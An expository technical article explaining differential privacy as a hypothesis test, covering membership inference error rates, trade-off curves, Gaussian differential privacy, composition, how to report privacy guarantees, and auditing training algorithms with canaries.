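# Differential privacy as a hypothesis test, for training algorithms and for single trained models

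## Background: differential privacy and guessing whether a record was used

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data. The definition dates from 2006. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the original paper, describes a trusted curator who holds a sensitive database and answers statistical questions about it. Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have since adopted differential privacy, according to *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019). In machine learning, the computation is training and the result is the trained model.

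### Why a model can give away its training data

A training algorithm takes a dataset and returns a model. For a neural network, the model is a long list of numbers called weights. The algorithm adjusts the weights repeatedly, each time in a direction that lowers the loss on a batch of training records. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. For a model that sorts things into classes, it is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right class, so a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69.

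That procedure lowers the loss on records outside the dataset only to the extent that they resemble the records inside it. A finished model therefore tends to have a lower loss on its training records than on fresh records from the same source. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define overfitting as a large gap of this kind. Some gap is normal even with the standard precautions against overfitting. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, took those precautions when they trained an image classifier on 25,000 small photographs. It classified 92% of unseen photographs correctly, and its accuracy on the training photographs was eight percentage points higher.

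Overfitting is enough to expose training records, but records can also be exposed without it. Yeom and colleagues showed that someone could tamper with a training algorithm so that its models still predict new data nearly as well but reveal exactly which records were in the training set. Even without tampering, some records remain exposed in models that do not overfit, and *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) studies how to find these records.

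### The definition

Differential privacy limits only the harm that comes from taking part in a study, not the harm that comes from what the study finds. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, illustrates this with a parable about Mary, a smoker. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums go up. They would have gone up just the same if she had stayed out of the study, so her participation didn't cause the increase.

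To make that precise, call two datasets *neighbouring* if they differ in one person's record, and call a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and releases an output a *mechanism*. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every event E,

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

E is any set of outputs, such as all models whose loss on Alice's record is below 0.1. The left side is the chance of E when the mechanism runs on S, and the right side caps it using the chance of E when the mechanism runs on S′.

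The parameter ε (epsilon) caps the ratio at e^ε, which is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1 and about 7.4 for ε = 2. With ε = 2, and ignoring δ, an event that has a 1% chance without Alice's record can have at most about a 7.4% chance with it. The condition applies to each pair of datasets in both orders, so the chance also can't fall below about 0.14%.

The parameter δ (delta) is an extra allowance on top of the ratio. When δ is zero, an output that cannot occur on one dataset cannot occur on its neighbour either. Dwork points out that this rules out letting anyone look at the raw data. A positive δ relaxes this requirement, but too large a δ weakens the protection badly. For example, a mechanism that publishes the entire dataset with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the inequality with ε = 0. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records,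 as Negoescu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) repeat in *Epsilon*.

The probabilities come only from the mechanism's own random choices. Both datasets are fixed, and they can be the worst case an adversary could choose.

Dong and colleagues use the example of the average cholesterol level of a group of patients. Suppose there are 100 patients with levels between 100 and 300 mg/dL. Swapping one patient for another changes the average by at most 2 mg/dL. If the curator releases the exact average, two datasets that differ in one patient can produce different numbers with certainty, so no finite ε satisfies the definition for any δ below 1. Suppose the curator instead adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, with scale 2/ε. Swapping one patient then changes the probability density of any released value by a factor of at most e^ε, which satisfies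 the definition. With ε = 1, the average error in the released value is 2 mg/dL.

Training works on the same principle but takes more steps. The usual private method limits how much each record can change the weights in any one update and adds random noise to the updates. *VaultGemma* (2025), Google's report on a one-billion-parameter language model, describes 100,000 such updates and states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

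The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Repeated sequences count as separate records, though the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Someone whose writing fills several sequences therefore gets a weaker guarantee than the headline figure. Other mechanisms protect all of one user's examples together, which *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) calls user-level privacy. Comparisons of published ε values also need to account for how authors define neighbouring datasets. Some add or remove a record, and others replace one. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so a guarantee of ε under the first definition becomes 2ε under the second, as Dwork and colleagues show.

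### Guessing membership from the loss

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. Geneticists had shown that they could detect a person's DNA in a pooled sample before Reza Shokri and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016).

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to learn whether it was used in training, which can itself be sensitive information. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that Alice's record was in the training data reveals her diagnosis. Membership inference is also about the simplest privacy attack, which makes it a convenient diagnostic for worse leaks.

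The most basic version, which Carlini and colleagues credit to Yeom's group, uses the gap in losses directly. It guesses "member" if the model's loss on the record is at or below some threshold, and "non-member" otherwise.

This is a statistical test. The *null hypothesis*, the default that the test abandons only on evidence, is that the record was not in the training data. The *rejection region* is the set of observations on which the test abandons the null and declares "member", which here means all losses up to the threshold. Suppose someone tries the rule on 100 members and 100 non-members, with a threshold of 0.1, and gets these (invented) counts:

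| | Loss ≤ 0.1: test declares "member" | Loss > 0.1: test declares "non-member" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 members | 60 | 40 |
| 100 non-members | 20 | 80 |

The *false positive rate* (FPR), or type I error, is the share of non-members that the test labels as members, which is 20% here. The *false negative rate* (FNR), or type II error, is the share of members that the test labels as non-members, which is 40%. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is one minus the FNR, or 60%. With a stricter threshold of 0.01, the test might label only 15 of the members and 2 of the non-members as members, which would lower the FPR to 2% and raise the FNR to 85%.

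Reducing the table to one figure, such as the 70% of guesses that were right, can hide how well the rule identifies members. On Carlini and colleagues' image classifier, for example, the loss rule guessed correctly 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest losses, where the rule should have been surest of membership, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest losses, all were non-members. The rule could therefore identify some non-members with confidence but was practically useless for identifying members. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, 0.1% or less. The loss rule's TPR at that level was zero.

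The two error rates must be kept separate, but they are easy to mix up because papers use different conventions. Dong and colleagues take the dataset *with* Alice as the null, so rejecting it means detecting her absence. Yeom and colleagues code members as 0 and non-members as 1, the reverse of the more common labelling. In their background section, Negoescu and colleagues call the false negative rate "type I" and reject the null when the loss is high, but their own method uses the opposite null and rejects when the loss is low. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) defines the true positive rate as the chance of answering "OUT" when the record was in. This is surely a slip, since that chance is the false negative rate.

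From here on, as in the table, the null hypothesis is always "not in the training data", so the FPR is always the type I error. It is the fraction of non-members that a test labels as members, whatever name a source uses for it. Swapping the two hypotheses swaps the type I and type II errors but doesn't change differential privacy, because its inequality already holds in both directions.

### Three sources of randomness

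An error rate is a frequency over repeated experiments, so something must vary between repetitions. In a membership experiment, the noise in training, the choice of records for the dataset, and the choice of which record to ask about can each vary. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) describes versions of this experiment as games. In each game, a challenger flips a coin and gives an adversary a model and a record, and the adversary guesses how the coin fell. The games differ in which random choices the challenger makes again each round.

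| Game | Records in the dataset | Training noise | Queried record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model and record | fresh | fresh | fresh |
| Fixed model | fixed | fixed | fresh |
| Fixed record | fresh | fresh | fixed |
| Fixed record and dataset | fixed | fresh | fixed |

In the first two games, the coin flip determines whether the queried record comes from the training set or the general population. In the last two, it determines whether the challenger includes one particular record when training the model.

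All four games produce an FPR and a TPR, but these rates have different meanings in each game. Yeom and colleagues proved that if a training algorithm is ε-differentially private (with δ = 0), then the TPR minus the FPR is at most e^ε − 1. Their result concerns the first game, so it limits an average over many datasets and trained models. The limit is also loose, because at ε = 2 it is about 6.4, while the difference between two rates can't exceed 1.

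Differential privacy corresponds to the last game, with the record and the rest of the dataset chosen to be as revealing as possible. Only the training noise varies. The coin picks which of the two neighbouring datasets the challenger uses, but each error rate is calculated for a fixed outcome of the coin, so the coin's randomness doesn't affect either rate. The guarantee relies on the noise alone because the noise is the only source of chance that the mechanism's designer controls. A guarantee that averaged over datasets would depend on an assumption about where people's data comes from, and it could fail for an unusual person.

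An outside auditor, or a company whose model took weeks to train, may have one finished model and no way to retrain it. The noise in the weights and the list of training records are already fixed. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) distinguishes evaluations that retrain many times, those that train once while randomising which records go in, and "zero-run" evaluations that begin after training is over. Only the zero-run kind is possible here, because the evaluator can vary only which record to ask about. This is the fixed-model game, and Ye and colleagues note that practical evaluations of released models commonly take this form. A TPR of 60% in this game means that 60 out of 100 training records fall below the threshold on this model. It doesn't measure the probability that a new training run would expose Alice.

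The ε of differential privacy cannot be determined from a model's weights alone. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same weights satisfies the definition with ε = 0. An algorithm that returns those weights if Alice's record is present and a blank model if it is absent does not satisfy it for any finite ε. When Alice's record is present, both algorithms return the same weights.

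*VaultGemma* contains both sorts of evidence. The bound of ε ≤ 2.0 comes from an analysis of the noise that the team added during training. Separately, the team took about a million samples of the training text, gave the finished model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model, all trained without differential privacy, had shown some. This second result is a fact about one set of weights, so it would still hold if the analysis of the noise contained a mistake, but it could not reveal that mistake.

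Still, the fixed-model game yields a false positive rate and a false negative rate, and one can put both into the inequality that defines differential privacy. Negoescu and colleagues do something close to this and call the result Epsilon*. But the ε in the definition limits how much one record can change the odds of what a training run produces. Once the run is over and its outcome is fixed, it is unclear what an epsilon for that one model would mean.

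## Turning the definition into a test and drawing its trade-off curve

A training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if the error rates of every membership test on its output satisfy two inequalities in ε and δ. Both inequalities follow from the definition in a few lines.

### From the definition to two error rates

Let S₀ be a dataset without Alice's record and S₁ a neighbouring dataset with it. A mechanism M runs on one of them, and an attacker who sees the output has to decide which one was used. If M is a training algorithm, the output is the whole model, including its weights. The attacker may know both datasets and every detail of the algorithm except the noise it drew.

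The attacker picks a rejection region R. In the loss test, R contains every model whose loss on Alice's record is at or below the threshold, but R can be any set of outputs. The two error rates are

FPR = Pr[M(S₀) ∈ R] and FNR = Pr[M(S₁) ∉ R].

Now apply the definition to the event R, with S₁ on the left:

Pr[M(S₁) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S₀) ∈ R] + δ.

The left side is the true positive rate, 1 − FNR, and the probability on the right is the FPR. Rearranging gives

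**FNR + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ.**

Next, apply the definition to the complement of R, the outputs on which the test declares "non-member", with S₀ on the left:

Pr[M(S₀) ∉ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S₁) ∉ R] + δ.

The left side is 1 − FPR and the probability on the right is the FNR, so

**FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ.**

Applying the definition to R with S₀ on the left, and to the complement of R with S₁ on the left, adds nothing new. It gives the same two conditions for the opposite test, which declares "member" exactly where this one declares "non-member".

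Suppose ε = 1 and δ = 0. An attacker with an FPR of 5% must then have an FNR of at least 1 − 2.72 × 0.05, or about 86%. Likewise, an FNR of 5% requires an FPR of at least about 86%. Adding the two conditions together also shows that the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most 1 − 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 2 and δ = 0, this limit is 0.76. The bound of e^ε − 1 from Yeom and colleagues is 6.4 for the same ε, which rules nothing out because the difference cannot exceed 1.

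Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, first interpreted the definition this way. They showed that under ε-differential privacy, any test of which of two people is in the database has a TPR of at most e^ε times its FPR. Their theorem covers only δ = 0 and only the direction from privacy to error rates. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, extended it to any δ and proved the converse, that a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if both conditions hold for every rejection region and every pair of neighbouring datasets.

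The converse follows by reversing the derivation. For any event E, taking E as the rejection region turns the condition that multiplies the FPR by e^ε into the definition's inequality with S₁ on the left. Taking the complement of E instead turns the condition that multiplies the FNR by e^ε into the inequality with S₀ on the left. Because the definition covers all events and all neighbouring pairs, the error conditions must hold for every rejection region and every neighbouring pair.

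The result requires the conditions to hold for every test and every pair of neighboring datasets. Suppose an algorithm trains with plenty of noise but also writes Alice's record into the last digits of the weights. A test based on the loss might do no better than a coin flip, and error rates of 50% and 50% satisfy both conditions even with ε = 0, but a test based on the last digits would make no errors. Or suppose a mechanism hides ordinary patients well but publishes the whole dataset whenever somebody's cholesterol is above 290. Every test on two datasets of ordinary patients would satisfy the conditions, but a patient with a level of 295 would have no protection. So a single test on a single pair of datasets can refute a claimed ε but can't establish one, which is why privacy audits produce lower bounds on ε.

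### The trade-off curve

Each test has one pair of error rates. An attacker can change the threshold to lower one rate, but this raises the other. For each FPR α, the *trade-off curve* gives the lowest FNR that any test can reach with an FPR of at most α.

An attacker who ignores the output and declares "member" with probability α has an FNR of 1 − α. The curve therefore never rises above the straight line 1 − α. If the curve lies on that line, the output doesn't help the attacker guess, and privacy is perfect. Privacy gets weaker as the curve falls below the line towards the corner where both errors are zero.

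A simple recipe gives the best possible test. Suppose the mechanism has finitely many outputs, and output y has probability p₀(y) without Alice's record and p₁(y) with it. Putting y into the rejection region raises the FPR by p₀(y) and the TPR by p₁(y). To maximize the TPR while keeping the FPR at or below α, an attacker should therefore add outputs in order of p₁(y)/p₀(y), highest first, until the FPR reaches α. If including the next output would push the FPR above α, the attacker can flip a biased coin and declare "member" on that output only some of the time, with the bias chosen to make the FPR exactly α.

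Any other region with the same FPR replaces some high-ratio outputs with lower-ratio ones, so its TPR can't be higher. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The ratio p₁(y)/p₀(y) is called the *likelihood ratio*, and the test that rejects when it is large is the *likelihood-ratio test*. Nobody can compute this ratio exactly for a neural network, because that requires the full distribution of weights that training could produce. Practical attacks therefore have error rates above the curve.

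For example, a mechanism called randomised response answers the question "Is Alice in the data?" truthfully with probability 75%. A "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a "no" has a ratio of 1/3, so the mechanism satisfies the definition with e^ε = 3, or ε ≈ 1.10, and δ = 0. An attacker who declares "member" on every "yes" has an FPR and an FNR of 25% each. To keep the FPR to 5%, the attacker can declare "member" on one "yes" in five, which gives a TPR of 15%. The trade-off curve consists of two straight segments, one from (0, 1) to (0.25, 0.25) and the other from there to (1, 0).

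Dong and colleagues defined privacy by the trade-off curve. A mechanism is *f-differentially private* (f-DP) if its trade-off curve never falls below a function f, for any pair of neighbouring datasets. They also worked out which functions can be trade-off curves. Such a function must be convex, continuous and non-increasing, and must lie on or below 1 − α. Because the definition covers each pair of neighbouring datasets in both orders, f can always be chosen to be symmetric, meaning that swapping the axes leaves it unchanged.

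### The curve for (ε, δ) and the curve for Gaussian noise

The original definition is a special case of f-DP. Solving the two error conditions for the FNR, and remembering that it can't be negative, gives

f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − α)}.

The graph of f has a steep piece with slope −e^ε and a shallow piece with slope −e^(−ε), which meet where both error rates equal (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). With e^ε = 3 and δ = 0, it is exactly the curve of the randomised response above. For positive δ, Kairouz and colleagues use a version that reveals the true answer outright with probability δ and otherwise behaves as before. Its error rates trace the whole of f. Somebody who knows only that a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private therefore can't rule out any pair of error rates on or above f, because the mechanism might be this one.

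Most private training adds noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and that produces a smooth curve. Suppose the attacker sees a single number x. It comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 if Alice's record was absent, and from one with mean μ and variance 1 if it was present. The likelihood ratio is e^(μx − μ²/2), which increases with x, so the best test declares "member" when x is above some threshold t. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The FPR is 1 − Φ(t), so an FPR of α needs t = Φ⁻¹(1 − α). The FNR is the chance that a draw centred on μ falls below t:

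f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

A mechanism with this guarantee satisfies *μ-Gaussian differential privacy* (μ-GDP). Detecting Alice's record is at least as hard as using one draw to tell those two bell curves apart.

The curator achieves this guarantee for a single released number by adding Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is the largest change one person can cause in that number, divided by μ. In the cholesterol example, where that change is 2 mg/dL, noise with a standard deviation of 2 mg/dL gives μ = 1. No finite ε works for Gaussian noise if δ is zero, because the likelihood ratio has no upper limit.

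As a rough guide, Dong and colleagues consider μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. They call μ = 3 basically non-private; at that level, an attacker can hold both error rates to about 7%. If one person contributes k records, a μ-GDP mechanism gives that person a guarantee of kμ.

### Converting between the two

Each (ε, δ) guarantee means that the trade-off curve lies above two straight lines. A mechanism usually satisfies many such guarantees, with a larger ε paired with a smaller δ. Taking the highest of all their lines at each α gives a single f that combines all the guarantees.

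To go from a curve to a pair, choose an ε and draw a line with slope −e^ε below the curve. Slide it upwards until it touches. The height at which it now crosses the vertical axis is 1 − δ. Mathematicians call a line that touches a convex curve without crossing it a supporting line. Because f is symmetric, the mirror-image line with slope −e^(−ε) touches it too, and so each (ε, δ) pair corresponds to a pair of supporting lines. As a formula,

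δ(ε) = the largest value, over all α, of 1 − f(α) − e^ε·α.

Since 1 − f(α) is the best TPR at an FPR of α, δ(ε) is the largest amount by which any test's TPR can exceed e^ε times its FPR. Dong and colleagues proved that a mechanism is f-DP exactly when it is (ε, δ(ε))-differentially private for every ε ≥ 0. Researchers call δ(ε) the *privacy profile*.

For Gaussian noise the largest value is easy to find. An output raises TPR − e^ε·FPR if its likelihood ratio is above e^ε, and lowers it otherwise. The best threshold is therefore where e^(μx − μ²/2) = e^ε, or x = ε/μ + μ/2. Putting that threshold into the two rates gives

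δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

When μ = 1 and the FPR is 5%, the threshold is 1.645. A draw centred on 1 exceeds it with probability 1 − Φ(0.645), or about 26%, which is the highest true positive rate any test can achieve at that FPR.

Now suppose the curator publishes only the ε that goes with δ = 10⁻⁵. The formula gives ε ≈ 4.38. As a check, Φ(−3.88) is about 0.0000522, and e^4.38 · Φ(−4.88) is about 79.8 × 0.00000053 = 0.0000423. Subtracting the second from the first gives about 0.00001, which is δ. The conversion table in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) gives 4.4, which matches to one decimal place.

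A reader who has only this pair must fall back on the two error conditions. At an FPR of 5%, the term e^ε·FPR is about 4, so the condition FNR + e^ε·FPR ≥ 1 − δ holds whatever the FNR is. The other condition requires an FNR of at least 0.95/79.8, or 1.2%. As far as the reader can tell, the TPR could be as high as 99%. The same comparison at other false positive rates looks like this:

| FPR | Best possible TPR when μ = 1 | Highest TPR that ε = 4.38, δ = 10⁻⁵ allows |
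|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.33% | 0.80% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 8.0% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 80% |
| 5% | 26% | 99% |
| 10% | 39% | 99% |

Both columns describe the same mechanism. The (ε, δ) pair is exact only where its lines touch the curve. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the steep line touches it at an FPR of about 0.00005%, or one false alarm in two million. An attacker would be even less interested in the mirror-image point, where the test misses one member in two million.

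### Processing an output, and releasing several

An attacker who sees only the model's loss on Alice's record has less information than one who sees the weights. A computation on a mechanism's output that doesn't use the data again can't make the datasets easier to tell apart. Any test on the processed output is also a test on the original output, since the attacker could do the processing and then apply the test. Every pair of FPR and FNR that is possible after processing was therefore already possible before it. Because of this property, called *post-processing*, a guarantee for the weights covers everything that anyone later does with the model.

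The converse follows from a theorem that David Blackwell proved in the 1950s. If one pair of distributions has a trade-off curve that lies nowhere below another pair's, then some randomised procedure turns the pair that is easier to distinguish into the harder one, without knowing which of the two distributions its input came from. Kairouz and colleagues use this to show that, for any two neighbouring datasets, one could simulate every (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism by processing the output of the leaky randomised response. Su (2024) concludes in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* that no measure of privacy loss that respects post-processing can contain more information than the trade-off curve, because any such measure must give the same value to two pairs of distributions with the same curve.

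*Composition* means running several mechanisms on the same data and letting the attacker see all the outputs. Noisy training is a composition of many updates, each starting from the weights the last one produced. The simplest rule is to add the parameters, so k mechanisms with the same ε and δ are together (kε, kδ)-differentially private. This bound is valid but can greatly overstate the privacy loss.

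Randomised response shows why. When it is run twice with independent noise, two "yes" answers have a likelihood ratio of 9, two "no" answers have 1/9, and one of each has 1, because the answers cancel. The trade-off curve has three straight pieces, from (0, 1) to (1/16, 7/16), to (7/16, 1/16), to (1, 0). Adding up the ε values gives e^ε = 9, which would allow an attacker to get both error rates down to 10%. On the true curve, the lowest value they can both have is 25%, the same as after a single answer. No single (ε, δ) pair produces this three-piece curve, so any one pair loses information. Kairouz and colleagues found the exact region of error rates that k mechanisms allow, and describing it takes a list of (ε, δ) pairs.

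Trade-off curves don't have this problem, since the composition of two f-DP mechanisms has a trade-off curve of its own. For Gaussian guarantees the rule is especially simple, and the squares of the parameters add:

μ_total = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μ_k²).

A hundred steps with μ = 0.1 therefore give μ = 1 overall, which converts to ε ≈ 3.1 at δ = 0.001. If we instead convert each step to an (ε, δ) pair first, each step has ε ≈ 0.34 at δ = 10⁻⁵, and adding up the pairs gives ε ≈ 34 at the same overall δ of 0.001.

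Even mechanisms that aren't Gaussian start to look Gaussian after many steps, much as sums of many small random quantities approach a normal distribution. Dong and colleagues proved a central limit theorem to this effect. For DP-SGD, the standard method of noisy training, Su gives the resulting approximation:

μ ≈ p·√(T·(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

Here p is the fraction of records in each batch, T is the number of updates, and σ is the noise level relative to the limit on one record's effect. For an image classifier trained with p = 0.328, T = 2,000 and σ = 9.4, the formula gives μ ≈ 1.56. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) reports 1.57 from an exact numerical calculation for the same settings.

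Outside such cases, composing curves is harder. Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi (2025), in *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy*, consider the lack of simple composition laws a significant drawback of f-DP, and derive general laws by translating trade-off curves into information-theoretic channels. Cadir, Najib and Shkel (2026), in *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints*, work out how mechanisms that satisfy several (ε, δ) guarantees at once compose, and use the result to approximate the composition of f-DP mechanisms.

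All of these rules assume that the attacker sees every intermediate model, but a company usually releases only the last one. The guarantee still holds for that model by post-processing, but it may greatly overstate the privacy loss. Su reports an example with logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained for 200 passes through the data. Counting every intermediate model gives ε ≈ 84 at δ = 10⁻⁵, while analyzing the last model alone gives 7.6. The last-model analysis relies on a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a single bowl), which neural networks don't have.

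### Definitions without an exact test

Several popular variants of differential privacy limit the *Rényi divergence* between the two output distributions. For an order γ greater than 1, this divergence is

D_γ = (1/(γ − 1)) · log E[(p₁(y)/p₀(y))^γ],

where the average is over outputs y from the dataset without Alice's record. It is a kind of average of the likelihood ratio, with more weight on large values as γ grows. Researchers like it because the divergences of successive steps simply add.

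Unlike (ε, δ), however, a limit on the Rényi divergence isn't equivalent to any set of conditions on the FPR and FNR. Balle, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Rényi Differential Privacy*, explain the difference by counting categories. A test sorts outputs into two groups, "member" and "non-member". The quantity behind (ε, δ), the largest value of TPR − e^ε·FPR, depends only on the best such split. To recover the Rényi divergence in general, one needs to sort outputs into arbitrarily many groups, and any two-way split loses some of it. (Their own statement of the two error conditions leaves out an e^ε. As printed, it would require the FPR and FNR to sum to at least 1 − δ, which is much stricter than differential privacy.)

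The mismatch can reverse the ranking of two pairs of distributions. Su describes one pair made of two unit-variance normals whose means differ by ε, and another made of the two answer distributions of a randomised response with parameter ε. With ε = 1, the normals have the larger Rényi divergence at every order, so by that measure they are easier to tell apart. But the largest possible gap between TPR and FPR is 38 percentage points for the normals and 46 for the randomised response.

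A Rényi guarantee still gives limits on error rates, but they are not exact. *Three Variants of Differential Privacy* (Asoodeh, Liao and colleagues, 2020) derives a region that must contain every achievable pair of error rates. It also gives the best possible conversion from a Rényi guarantee of a given order to (ε, δ). In the paper's examples, this conversion allowed about 100 more training updates than the previous rule for the same privacy budget.

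### Which number to publish

Papers on private machine learning normally report one (ε, δ) pair, with δ fixed at a small value. Kulynych notes in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* that, by informal convention, any ε below 10 is considered acceptable. Gomez and colleagues argue that researchers should report μ instead wherever it fits.

Their main complaint is the loss of information shown in the worked example above. For the image classifier with μ = 1.57, the TPR at an FPR of 10% is at most 61%. From the corresponding pair at δ = 10⁻⁵, a reader could conclude only that the TPR is at most 99.95%, which makes a moderate guarantee look almost worthless.

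They also point out that ε values are comparable only when the δ values match, but authors commonly set δ according to dataset size. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ has μ = 1.26. One with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 1.31, so it is slightly less private despite its smaller ε.

Their proposal is to compute the exact trade-off curve numerically and then find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve lies nowhere above it. That μ is always a valid guarantee. To check how much it exaggerates the risk, they measure how far one would have to shift the exact curve, down and to the left by equal amounts, before it lay nowhere above the published one. They call this distance the regret. For the image classifier, the regret is 0.1% with μ and about 22% with the single pair. If the regret is below 1%, the published μ overstates the largest gap between TPR and FPR by at most two percentage points.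 As a rule of thumb, they found that DP-SGD meets this standard with σ of at least 2 and at least 400 updates. (They assume that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, and that each record enters each batch independently at random.)

A value of μ can also mean weaker privacy than it first appears to. Gomez and colleagues calculate μ = 2.702 for TopDown, the algorithm the US Census Bureau used to protect its 2020 figures. At that level, an ideal attacker who knew everything except whether one person was in the data could keep both error rates to about 9%.

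Some researchers have objected that Gaussian differential privacy is only an approximation for large numbers of steps. Earlier work did use it that way and sometimes understated the privacy loss as a result, but the objection doesn't apply to a μ computed from the exact curve. Others have objected that reporting μ with a regret still takes two numbers, as reporting ε with δ does. Gomez and colleagues answer that μ is valid and comparable whatever the regret is, which isn't true of ε without δ. That seems right, although a reader who sees a high regret will still want the full curve.

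The better argument for keeping (ε, δ) is that a Gaussian curve can't describe some mechanisms, and Gomez and colleagues give several examples themselves. Every mechanism with a guarantee of ε and δ = 0 satisfies μ-GDP for some μ, but the converted guarantee can be much weaker. For example, ε = 1 converts to μ ≈ 1.23. At an FPR of 0.1%, the original guarantee limits the TPR to 0.27%, while the converted one allows 3.2%. In such a case ε is the better number to publish, especially since attacks are most convincing at low false positive rates.

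A guarantee with a positive δ may not translate into any finite μ. For example, a mechanism that publishes the whole dataset with probability δ lets an attacker identify some members with no risk of a false positive. On a Gaussian curve, a TPR above zero always requires an FPR above zero, so no finite μ covers this mechanism. For other methods, including a noisy voting step in PATE, a family of private training algorithms, nobody has yet worked out a general trade-off curve. In these cases, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest available guarantee, which may be a table of points on the curve, alongside the usual ε at a fixed δ.

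Existing rules and guidelines also use ε, and translating them into μ requires choosing how to measure an attacker's success. Kulynych and Honkela look for the μ that gives an attacker the same best-case success as a given ε with δ = 0. For ε = 1, matching the ratio of TPR to FPR gives μ = 0.40 at an FPR of 1% and μ = 0.23 at an FPR of 0.001%. They suggest μ = ε/5 as a cautious general rule, or ε/3 where very unlikely events don't matter. These rules are for setting a privacy budget. When the mechanism and its curve are known, the exact conversion is better.

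## Checking a training algorithm by experiment

A company may believe that its training algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private when the code contains a mistake, such as too little noise. A *privacy audit* is an experiment that can expose the mistake. The auditor attacks the algorithm with a membership test, measures the FPR and FNR, and checks them against the two error conditions. Solved for ε, those conditions are

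ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) and ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR).

Say the company claims ε = 2 with δ = 10⁻⁵, and a test has an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 60%. The first formula gives ε ≥ ln(0.40/0.02), or about 3.0, so the claim is false.

In *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Lu, Munoz and colleagues (2022) mention real cases of such mistakes: random-number generators that don't draw uniformly and flawed published versions of a well-known private algorithm. They add that a privacy failure is likely to make a model more accurate. A developer who picks the most accurate model at a given ε will therefore tend to pick a faulty one.

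An audit can refute a privacy claim but can't confirm it. Lu and colleagues describe auditing as a search for a *witness*, meaning two neighbouring datasets and a rejection region whose probabilities under the two datasets prove a lower bound on ε. A better witness raises the bound, but nobody can try every witness. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, compare auditing to cryptanalysis, where researchers attack ciphers to learn how to design and use them. If the best attack gives ε ≥ 1 and the proof gives ε ≤ 4, the proof's bound may be loose or the attack may be weak.

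### Training many times

The direct method uses a *canary*, a record that the auditor includes in only some training runs. The auditor trains, say, 500 models without the canary and 500 with it, using fresh noise each time, and applies the same membership test to every model. The share of models trained without the canary that the test labels "member" estimates the FPR, and the share of models trained with it that the test labels "non-member" estimates the FNR.

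These estimates can mislead. If the test labels none of the 500 models in the first group "member", the measured FPR is zero and the formula gives an infinite ε. But a true FPR of 0.3% would produce the same count more than one time in five. Auditors therefore replace each measured rate with an upper confidence limit, usually the Clopper–Pearson limit. This can be set, for example, at the largest true rate that would give a count at or below the observed one 2.5% of the time. If both limits are set this way, the chance that either is too low is at most 5%, so the resulting bound on ε holds with 95% confidence.

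For example, suppose the test outputs "member" for 10 of the 500 models trained without the canary and "non-member" for 300 of the 500 trained with it. The measured rates are 2% and 60%, as before, but their upper limits are about 3.7% and 64.3%. Using these limits lowers the bound on ε from 3.0 to 2.3, which still refutes a claim of ε = 2 but not a claim of ε = 2.5.

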